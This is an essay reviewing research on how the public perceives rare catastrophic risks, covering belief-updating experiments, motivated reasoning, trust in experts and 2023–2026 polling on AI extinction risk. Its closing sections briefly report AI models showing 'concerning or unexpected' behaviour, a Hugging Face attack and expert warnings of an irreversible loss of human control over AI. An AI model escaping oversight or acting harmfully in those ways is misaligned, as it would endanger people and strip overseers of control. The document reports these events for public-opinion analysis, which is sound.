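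Not everyone makes these mistakes. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* found that 63% of people in a hurricane insurance experiment made choices consistent with the standard economic theory of rational decisions. *Insurance decisions for low-probability losses* found that people bought more insurance when losses were less likely, the opposite of what we would expect if they rounded small probabilities down to zero.

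Whether people ignore a small risk or overreact to it seems to depend largely on whether it worries them. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large sums of money and very small probabilities of loss. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague, worry predicted what people would pay much better than their estimates of the chance of a loss did. Making the loss 1,000 times as likely had almost no effect on what they would pay.

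Sunstein describes risks as "off-screen" until something brings them "on-screen". A vivid image can do this even if the odds haven't changed. If catastrophic risks work the same way, the public could go straight from ignoring one to panicking about it.

An individual can sensibly ignore a 1-in-500,000 chance of death, but Sunstein argues that a government can't, because if 200 million people each face that risk, about 400 will die. For a disaster that would kill everyone on Earth at once, the same probability gives an expected loss of 16,000 people, even though almost certainly nobody would die.

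### Is extinction uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the war that kills everyone would deprive humanity of its whole future.

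Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this to the public. They compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%, choosing 80% to make recovery more plausible. They asked people who ranked these from best to worst in that order which difference was greater. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. Other groups answered altered versions of the question:

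| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

As Parfit expected, most people think losing the first 80% of humanity is worse than losing the remaining 20%. That is consistent with counting lives, because 80% is four times as many people as 20%. To agree with Parfit that the final loss is worse, they would also have to give weight to people who don't exist yet. In another study by Schubert and colleagues, Americans were close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better.

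The altered versions suggest that sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the future. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when people were sterilised and nobody died, though the sterilisation result in the United States could have been chance. The reminder that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future, but not from extinction, more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad in both countries. Some people may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, but half the British group and most of the American group still didn't say extinction was uniquely bad.

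The utopia version told people that the future would be wonderful, rather than just reminding them about it. Its results therefore show that people care about what extinction would destroy, but don't show that they believe so much is at stake. Of 28 people who already considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt. They may have chosen the cause because they held that view, or learned the view from others who support the cause.

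### How likely is likely enough?

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median American answer was 30%, six times the median estimate of the actual chance. In China, the median threshold was 40% and the median estimate was 15%. With about 8 billion people alive, a 30% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 2.4 billion lives.

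To make the stakes clearer, the researchers then had some of 1,000 American participants first answer the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on how participants would divide resources between preventing extinction and current problems such as healthcare and education.

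In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences, and most did well on the practice problems. The training did not change their thresholds or priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, perhaps because they had just been thinking carefully about probabilities.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Another explanation may be that people don't think expected loss alone should decide priorities. They would have a point, because it also matters how much a given effort would reduce the risk. In the first American survey, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, but the researchers didn't ask by how much. Someone who thinks a billion dollars would barely change the risk could reasonably spend it on hospitals.

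### The tragedy of the uncommons

When fishermen share a lake, each gains by catching more, and together they may empty it. People can learn from such losses, known as tragedies of the commons, and agree on rules. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that the rarest and largest risks pose a different problem, and that societies misjudge and mismanage them for three main reasons. Few people can recall an example, large death tolls numb people, and the law does little to deter those who create the danger. A company that might have to pay for an oil spill has a reason to prevent it, but a large enough catastrophe may destroy both the company and the courts that could make it pay.

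Wiener concludes that the best case for acting early on catastrophic risks depends more on the impossibility of learning from experience than on scientific uncertainty, since people can safely study many uncertain dangers by trial and error. But Wiener also warns that precautions can address the wrong danger, or reduce one catastrophic risk while creating another.

Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophic risks, though the public usually worries more about familiar dangers. The evidence is mixed. US voters rated AI's risks higher than experts did, but the public's priorities fit Wiener's argument better. In one of Coleman's surveys, Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight social issues, ahead of only transport and car crashes.

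### Large numbers are easy to claim

People who shrug at a warning of a billion deaths may be sceptical rather than numb. Saying "a billion" is as easy as saying "a million", and someone who wants attention or money has a reason to pick the larger number. In a 2009 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger without a weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises to repay him many times over the next day. The man thinks repayment is very unlikely, so the mugger raises the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Anyone who always multiplies the reward by its probability, without becoming more sceptical as the promise grows, can be exploited in this way.

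It is sensible to treat a warning as less likely to be correct the more deaths it predicts. Suppose that 1 in 100 warnings of a million deaths prove correct, but only 1 in 100,000 warnings of a billion. The expected loss is then 10,000 deaths in both cases, so there is no reason to worry more about the larger claim. Very deadly events are rarer than less deadly ones, so some extra doubt about larger claims is reasonable even when the person giving the warning is honest.

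How heavily people discount a warning should depend on the evidence, which can be more than someone's word. Inspectors can count nuclear warheads, and scientists can test models of how smoke from burning cities would affect harvests. The discount must be very large to cancel out stakes as high as human extinction. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. If such a catastrophe killed everyone alive today, the expected death toll would be nearly ten million. The sceptic could still object that nobody knows how to reduce the risk, or that an estimate this small is too unreliable to multiply by eight billion.

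## Unwelcome news and group loyalty

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people's wishes affect what they conclude. People facing a catastrophic risk want the future to be safe, and they also want to keep agreeing with their friends. It is hard to show that either wish affects their beliefs, because someone who dismisses a warning of a billion deaths may have good reason to doubt it.

### Scoring a reaction to news

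In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan introduced the belief-update task. A participant first estimates the chance that some misfortune, such as a burglary, will happen to them. They then see how often it happens to people like them, and later they estimate their own chance again. The news is good if the official figure is lower than their first estimate and bad if it is higher. People who start further from the official figure have more to correct, so many later studies divide the change by the original error:

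update score = change between the two estimates ÷ gap between the first estimate and the official figure

Suppose someone puts their chance of being burgled at 40%, reads that the figure is 30%, and then says 34%. Their first estimate was 10 points too high and they lowered it by 6, so they score 0.6 for this piece of good news. If they typically score 0.3 for bad news, their bias towards good news is 0.3.

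Sharot and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, found the same pattern in a study of 32 people and 80 misfortunes. Participants remembered the official figures equally well whether the news was good or bad, so they had not simply forgotten the bad news.

### When bad news is really good news

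Punit Shah and colleagues argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the pattern is a statistical artefact. To illustrate one of their objections, someone with strong locks might think that the average person has a 40% chance of being burgled and that their own chance is half that, or 20%. They learn that the average is really 30%, so they lower their own estimate to 15%, which is a reasonable response to good news. But the task counts the 30% as bad news because it is higher than their own 20%, and records that they moved the wrong way. A few such trials can make a sensible person appear to resist bad news.

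Shah's team showed that simulated people who followed Bayes' rule could appear to have the same bias, and the team found no good evidence of optimism in its five experiments.

Garrett and Sharot had already addressed part of this problem in 2014 by asking participants to estimate the average risk as well as their own. When they classified news as good or bad by comparing it with the estimated average, people still revised their estimates of their own risk more after good news. In a 2017 reply to Shah, they also argued that the simulations used assumptions that did not match real participants, and that people followed Bayes' rule more closely after good news than after bad.

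*Optimism where there is none* (2022), by Jason Burton and colleagues, presents the most awkward result for the claim that people update more on good news than on bad. Its 300 participants completed versions of the belief-updating task about neutral events, which they had little reason to hope for or fear. Their answers still looked biased, and the results varied with the method of analysis. Wishful thinking can't explain a bias about events that people neither want nor fear. People may still favour good news about themselves, but this task is a poor way to show it.

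Even if the bias is real, it may not apply to catastrophes. Garrett and Sharot used only misfortunes with a chance of between 10% and 70%, so their results are weak evidence about a risk of 1 in 1,000. They also found that the bias was much less robust when people revised their estimates of the average risk. Participants had received more good news than bad about the averages (about 45 trials versus 31), and once the researchers allowed for this, the difference between responses to good and bad news was no longer significant. Nuclear war and human extinction threaten everyone at once, so a person's estimate of either is more like an estimate of the average risk than an estimate of their own risk of being burgled.

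### Hopes and fears about the climate

Cass Sunstein, Sharot and two colleagues tested how people respond to news about a shared risk in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* (2017). They asked about 300 Americans how much temperatures would rise by 2100, then told them that scientists had revised their forecasts either down or up. People who doubted that humans were changing the climate lowered their estimates after the good news but barely changed them after the bad. Strong believers changed their estimates much more after the bad news than after the good.

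Both groups were therefore more willing to accept news that fitted what they already thought. Strong believers reacted more to bad news, which a wish for a cool planet can't explain. They may have liked being proved right, or they may have found an upward revision more credible because it fitted the other evidence they knew. A doubter who expects little warming has the same kind of reason to distrust a forecast of a lot of warming.

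The evidence is less clear on whether people in general favour good news about the climate. Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025), in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, gave Germans 20 possible consequences of climate change, with a scientific forecast for each. In their first study, of 109 people, slightly more favoured bad news (48%) than good (43%). In their second, of 604 people, 47% favoured good news and 33% favoured bad. The average bias was small, and an earlier study by Kube using the same task had not found one.

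The larger study also asked what people did for the environment, such as how they travelled and whether they saved energy, and 407 participants answered again four weeks later. Those who had favoured good news reported doing slightly less than others who had started from the same level. But earlier behaviour explained about 41% of the variation in later behaviour, and the bias explained only about one percentage point more. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and the behaviour was self-reported. Dismissing bad news may make people feel less urgency, as Kube and colleagues suggest, but the influence could also run the other way, because people who don't want to give up their cars have a reason to dismiss bad news.

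The scoring also has weaknesses. Someone who says 41%, reads that the figure is 40% and then says 44% has moved by three times their original error, so one careless answer can count for more than several careful ones. As Kube and colleagues describe it, the score also ignores the direction of the change, so this person would get a 3 despite moving away from the evidence.

Halfway through the task, the researchers showed each person one of several videos. Some videos covered the dangers of climate change, some covered the dangers and what people could do about them, and some explained the optimistic bias. A control group watched a scene from the football film *Bend It Like Beckham*. The bias shrank in the second half of the task, but none of the other videos reduced it reliably more than the football scene did.

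### Dinner in France

Most studies of belief updating use either invented evidence or fairly common misfortunes. In *Dinner with Bayes*, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2018) studied a real but small risk, that of falling ill from eating fish, which is about 6 in 10,000 a year in France. Because people handle such small probabilities badly, the researchers asked 987 French fish-eaters to suppose they would get food poisoning in the next year and to estimate the chance that fish would be the cause.

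The average answer was 31%. Participants then learned that fish caused 16% of cases, and read about how the average consumer bought, stored and cooked it. Their average answer fell to 23%, about halfway to the official figure. Eighty-seven people changed their answer to exactly 16%, and 170 kept their original answer.

It would be a mistake to expect everyone to reach 16%, since someone who eats a lot of raw fish really does run a higher risk. Rheinberger and Hammitt therefore looked for patterns in the revisions, and their statistical model sorted people into four types:

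| Type | People |
|---|---|
| Moved most of the way to the official figure | 330 |
| Moved part of the way | 296 |
| Hardly moved | 207 |
| Moved in a way that didn't fit the information | 154 |

The boundaries between types are blurry, and the model assigned only 18% of people to a type with at least 90% probability. But older, less educated and less numerate people were more likely to belong to the last two types, so trouble with numbers could explain much of what looks like a refusal to learn. The study offers little support for wishful thinking. The initial estimates of 61% of participants were above the official figure, so the new information was good news for them, yet on average people gave their own earlier answer about 20% more weight than the new information. Rheinberger and Hammitt also cite research by the economist Kip Viscusi in which people given conflicting reports on air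 pollution put too much weight on the most alarming ones.

The method could suit catastrophic risks. A researcher could ask people to suppose that some disaster will kill a tenth of humanity this century, and to give the chance that AI will be the cause. People would then not have to choose between figures like 2% and 1 in 30 million. But a lower answer after receiving information would not show that people thought AI was safer, because the information might only have reminded them of other causes. The fish question has the same problem, since the information may have made people think of chicken. In the French study, the slider was also marked with the official figure the second time people answered, which is a strong hint.

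### Loyalty and arithmetic

Americans who are good with numbers disagree more about climate change than those who are not, which suggests that trouble with numbers is not the main obstacle to agreement. Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Americans for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). People who favour equality and collective responsibility were more worried about climate change than people who favour social hierarchy and individual responsibility, and the gap was widest among those who knew the most science and were best with numbers.

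Kahan's explanation is cultural cognition, the idea that people fit their beliefs about risk to the values of the group they belong to. One person's opinion of climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but that person can suffer a lot for holding an opinion that offends their friends or colleagues. Believing what the group believes can therefore be in a person's interest, even if everyone would be better off if people followed the evidence. People who reason well may just be better at defending their group's position.

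*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on whether people use their skills this way, which a survey can't show. About 1,100 Americans had to draw a conclusion from a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. For some, the numbers were about a skin cream, and more numerate people got the answer right more often. For others, the same numbers were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics.

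This result has not held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested the same idea on a large random sample of Americans and found no link between skill with numbers and politically motivated reasoning (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, 2023). The pattern in the 2012 survey may have another cause, such as better-informed people knowing more about what their own side thinks.

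### How careful people can drift apart

James Druckman and Mary McGrath offer a rival account in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They argue that people who want only to be accurate will still disagree if they start with different beliefs and trust different sources, and that most studies can't distinguish these people from those defending a group.

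Updating by Bayes' rule can produce a pattern that looks like tribalism. Suppose two people hear that an institute has declared some danger real. Both think there is a 50% chance that the institute is always right and a 50% chance that it picks its verdicts by tossing a coin. Before the announcement, the first person thought the danger was 1% likely to be real, and the second thought it was 50% likely. The verdict triples the odds for both, so the first moves to about 3% and the second to 75%.

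The first person should also trust the institute less, because it has just said something they find very implausible. Their trust should fall from 50% to about 2%, while the second person's stays at 50%. Now suppose the institute says a second, unrelated danger is real, and both people had thought this one 20% likely. The first person's estimate rises only to about 21%, while the second's rises to 43%. The same report has made them disagree about a danger they had agreed on, even though neither cares what their friends think.

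An experiment that only shows two political groups reacting differently to one report therefore can't establish motivated reasoning. Paying people for correct answers is a better test. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues offered Americans small payments for answering correctly on questions that usually divide the parties, and for admitting when they didn't know. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank sharply. Since a payment gives people no new information, some of them must have been giving answers that favored their party instead of reporting what they believed. Researchers could run the same test with questions about AI that will be settled within a year or two, but not with questions about extinction, because no one could be paid if it happened.

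### Do corrections backfire?

Correcting people who have strong group loyalties could make them surer of their mistake. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a backfire effect in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). When conservatives in one experiment read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, they became more likely to believe that it had them.

The finding became famous but proved very hard to replicate. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people for *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), and none backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts even when the facts were bad for their own side. Nyhan has since written that backfire is rare and does not explain why political misperceptions last. He thinks they last because the effects of corrections fade and because politicians and media keep repeating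 the claims. The conversations in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories fit this newer view.

Warnings could still backfire on people's behaviour even when they do not backfire on their beliefs. In the German study, women who saw the videos about the dangers of climate change reported doing more for the environment four weeks later, while men reported doing less. Kube and colleagues had predicted that women would respond better, and suggest that men may resent being pushed. But the difference only just reached statistical significance, only a quarter of the original sample were men, and men who watched the football scene unexpectedly reported doing more.

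### Is AI risk becoming partisan?

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023 that AI would end humanity. In 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If each poll included about 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, sampling error could easily move the gap by 10 points, but rarely by 20. Changes in the questions could matter more, but the choice of starting poll probably doesn't explain a 19-point rise among liberals, because results for the public as a whole differed little. In the first poll on the subject, on 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about their concern after asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development. The pause question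 mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints, YouGov ran a second poll that dropped the question about human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to the end. It also skipped the concern question for the 10% who had already called extinction by AI impossible. Both polls found 46% of Americans concerned. YouGov (2023) used the original wording again on 20 November and got 43%.

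Concern also did not rise steadily. YouGov (2025) found that 37% of Americans were concerned in March 2025 and 43% in June, no more than in 2023. Either most of the rise among liberals came after June, or falling concern among other people had offset it.

Pew Research Center asks a milder question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Its figures at first seem to contradict YouGov's, because Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) describes two parties coming together:

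| | 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ending humanity (YouGov)** | | **2026** |
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |
| **AI in daily life (Pew)** | | **June 2025** |
| Democrats | 46% | 51% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% |

But in both surveys the left became more worried relative to the right, by 20 points in YouGov's and 14 in Pew's. In Pew's, that closed the gap, because Republicans had started out much more worried. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the national average at 52% in both 2023 and June 2026, so the average doesn't show these shifts.

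In other polls from 2026, Democrats were also more worried than Republicans. Early in the year, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. By September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). However, when Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on reasoning, asked Americans about 16 worries in October 2025, it found that politics had no significant effect on their overall concern. That total included worries about privacy, jobs and the suffering of AI systems, so it could easily hide a divide over extinction.

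This evidence doesn't show that people are following their party. Republicans may be calmer because their party is in power. In March 2025, 54% of them trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, while Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union. A worried Democrat and a calm Republican could agree about what AI might do and disagree only about whether the government would prevent the harm. If trust in the government is the main reason for the partisan gap, the gap should narrow or reverse under a Democratic president. But that trust can't fully explain the gap, because the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited had already risen from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, mostly under President Biden.

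Liberals and conservatives also respond to different messengers. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals found warnings from the heads of AI companies fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Its respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

On practical questions about AI, opinion in both parties has recently moved in the same direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares surveys from February–March and June–July, with mostly the same respondents. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose much faster, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. A nearby data centre affects people directly, whatever their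 party says about it. Kahan would expect loyalty to matter most when an opinion has no practical consequences for the person who holds it, as with opinions about extinction.

Climate change is a discouraging precedent for AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat to the country rose from 58% to 78% in the decade to 2022, while the share of Republicans stayed at a little over 20%. Worry about AI causing extinction has now also grown on only one side. The difference so far is that over 40% of conservatives are worried about AI too.

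## Expert warnings and trust in those who give them

Most people can't check whether an AI system could escape human control, just as they can't check a claim about a new virus or a reactor design, but they can still form a view of the person making the claim. In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that when people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities in charge of it thought it less risky. Trust made no clear difference when people knew a lot about the hazard.

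### Judging the speaker

A listener has to judge whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth and would tell it. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on questions such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some students thought the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all the topics, a net 23% of readers moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source, compared with 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source.

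People judge speakers as more honest when they argue against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was unpersuasive when arguing that prosecutors should have less power, but very persuasive when arguing that they should have more. People also judge speakers by their actions. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found in 2016 that Americans gave less weight to a climate researcher's advice after learning that the researcher had a large carbon footprint. An executive who warns about AI while building it is open to the same objection.

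Doubts about a speaker's honesty can remove most of a warning's effect on a listener's beliefs. Suppose that a sincere expert would issue a warning 60% of the time if some danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, and that someone seeking publicity would issue one 80% of the time either way. A listener who thinks the speaker is equally likely to be either should give the warning a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.5, or 1.4, which would raise an estimate of 20% to about 26%. If the listener were certain of the speaker's sincerity, the ratio would be 3 and the estimate would rise to 43%. The speaker must also be competent, because a warning from an honest person who would be just as frightened if the danger were imaginary gives the listener no reason to change the estimate.

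Trusting someone can lower or raise concern, depending on what they say. People who trust a nuclear operator tend to worry less about reactors, and people who trust climate scientists tend to worry more about the climate. The heads of AI companies both warn about the technology and control it, so someone who trusted them completely might believe that the danger is serious and that these leaders will deal with it.

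### Telling people that scientists agree

Dishonesty or error is a less likely explanation for agreement among many experts than for one expert's opinion, provided that the many didn't all get their opinion from the same source. Sander van der Linden and colleagues based a theory of persuasion on this idea in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. According to the gateway belief model, telling people that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change raises their estimate of the agreement. In the model, the higher estimate strengthens their belief in climate change and their worry about it, which in turn increase their support for action.

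The first experiment, with 1,104 Americans, clearly raised people's estimates of the agreement. It was less clear whether the message also changed their own beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and found no significant difference in either between people who saw the message and the control group. In 2019 van der Linden and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, and this time belief, worry and support for public action all rose.

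Bojana Većkalov and colleagues then ran *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), with 10,527 people recruited online. The results for the 97% message were as follows. The last column translates each effect into the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the message would score higher than one who didn't, where 50% means no effect:

| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations | Chance of scoring higher |
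|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief in climate change and its human causes | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 53% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect found | |

People learned what scientists thought, but most kept roughly the same opinion. The message's effect on belief was at most about a fifth as large as its effect on their perception of agreement among scientists, and its effect on worry was so small that it could have been chance. Adding that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis did not make the message more effective.

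The message had more effect on people who distrusted climate scientists and on people with right-wing views, because they had underestimated the agreement most and so had the most to correct. Distrust therefore didn't stop the message from working, and the message didn't drive political groups further apart.

A larger sample can't solve one problem with the gateway model. Researchers can randomly decide who sees the message, but not whose estimate of expert agreement goes up. If the same people become surer of the consensus and more worried, the first change may have caused the second. Or they may just have paid more attention than everyone else, or tried harder to give the answers the researchers wanted.

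### When the experts disagree

Nobody could honestly write the same message about AI catastrophe, because the 97% describes agreement on a finding about something scientists have already measured. AI researchers disagree about a forecast, and most of them express it as a probability. In surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. A campaigner could truthfully report that half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more, and an opponent could just as truthfully report that half put it at 5% or less.

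When consensus messages about climate change work, they do so by correcting people who underestimate how much scientists agree. Some people already think AI is more dangerous than experts say, which may be why the appeal to expert opinion did so badly in the AI Impacts poll. An accurate summary of expert opinion would reassure these people, which makes it a poor way to raise concern but is no reason not to publish it.

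When hundreds of scientists sign an open letter warning of a risk, readers learn that many experts are worried but not what share of experts that is. News reports that quote one expert on each side leave out the proportions too. Derek Koehler showed in 2016 that such quotations make it harder for people to tell where experts stand, even when people are also given the proportions. Participants saw how many members of an expert panel took each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from each side saw less difference between questions on which the experts mostly agreed and questions on which they were split.

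AI researchers did broadly agree in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues that research on reducing the risks of AI deserved higher priority. A message reporting this agreement would be accurate and might resemble the climate message more closely, but nobody seems to have tested whether it changes what the public thinks.

### Two weeks in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes what other Anthropic staff wrote that evening. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger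 thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another researcher there, wrote that more senior employees at AI developers were generally more concerned.

The posts spread quickly. Coxon's resignation post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, put the figure at more than 150 million a day later. One person can account for many views, but probably few warnings about a catastrophic risk have reached so many people so fast.

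Experts disagreed in public. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, said there was now a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, found security specialists who took the recorded incidents seriously but thought the right response was tighter oversight, not panic.

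The heads of the AI companies mostly added to the alarm. A few days before Coxon's resignation, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening phase. By 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay urging American companies to cooperate on slowing down. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported that day.

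### What the polls found

Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, starting five days after the resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the main results. Of those questioned, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity: 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. The risk was very small or nonexistent according to 22%.

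Three more national polls appeared before the end of the month:

| Poll | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | Conducted 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most Americans worried |
| YouGov for *The Economist* | Conducted 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
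| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Small differences in wording matter in these polls. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can reasonably be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival and also tell Public First that the risk is very small. The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans think a catastrophe is likely. In June 2025, 43% told YouGov they were concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race", but the 30-point difference doesn't show that concern rose by that much, because a threat to survival can be much milder than the end of the species.

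President Trump made his "hoax" remark on the second day of Public First's three-day poll. Sixty per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. So as a group, Trump's supporters did not share his view that week, though some had answered before the remark and others may not have heard about it.

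### How much did the warnings change?

The September 2026 warnings reached almost everybody at once through posts, interviews and front pages, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, as there would be in a natural experiment. The next best evidence would be answers to an identical question asked just before 8 September, but no earlier poll appears to have asked about human survival in the words that Public First or Quinnipiac used. Their polls show that Americans were worried after the warnings, but not how much the warnings changed opinion, if at all.

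Quinnipiac did repeat a different question. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite, little changed from its March poll. The warnings therefore probably didn't turn people against AI in general. But the warnings were about extinction, and a person can become frightened of what AI may do in 2030 without changing their opinion of how it affects their daily life.

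Attitudes toward AI were also worsening before Coxon resigned. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, a rise Semafor reported in July. (Gallup's figure is lower than Quinnipiac's at least partly because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did.) So at least part of any change between 2025 and late September 2026 came before the warnings.

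YouGov's question about the end of the human race has the best record of repeated use. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey from 27 November to 3 December 2024 in which 36% were concerned, seven points lower than in June 2025. Concern can therefore move that far in about half a year without a viral resignation. The more recent rise to 61% among liberals doesn't settle whether the warnings raised concern either. If YouGov asked them before 8 September, the warnings can't have caused the rise, and if it asked them afterwards, more than two years of other news could also have contributed.

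The same series provides a limited test of an earlier warning. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be given the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov polled Americans before the statement, in April, and after it, in November, and concern was three points lower in November. If the statement did raise concern, the increase was either small or faded within six months.

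British answers from that year look different. YouGov (2023) periodically asks Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, then 17% shortly after the statement. No other cause gained. Support for government contingency plans against AI rose by 20 points to 64%, yet Britons were no more likely to expect humanity to die out in their lifetime. The last two polls used identical wording, but the cause of the change between them is uncertain because OpenAI released ChatGPT during the intervening 15 months.

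In September 2026, OpenAI announced six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, which PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) covered on 17 September. More details of the Hugging Face attack came out the same week. Anyone who became more worried about AI that month could have been responding to what the models had done, to what Coxon had written about them, or to both.

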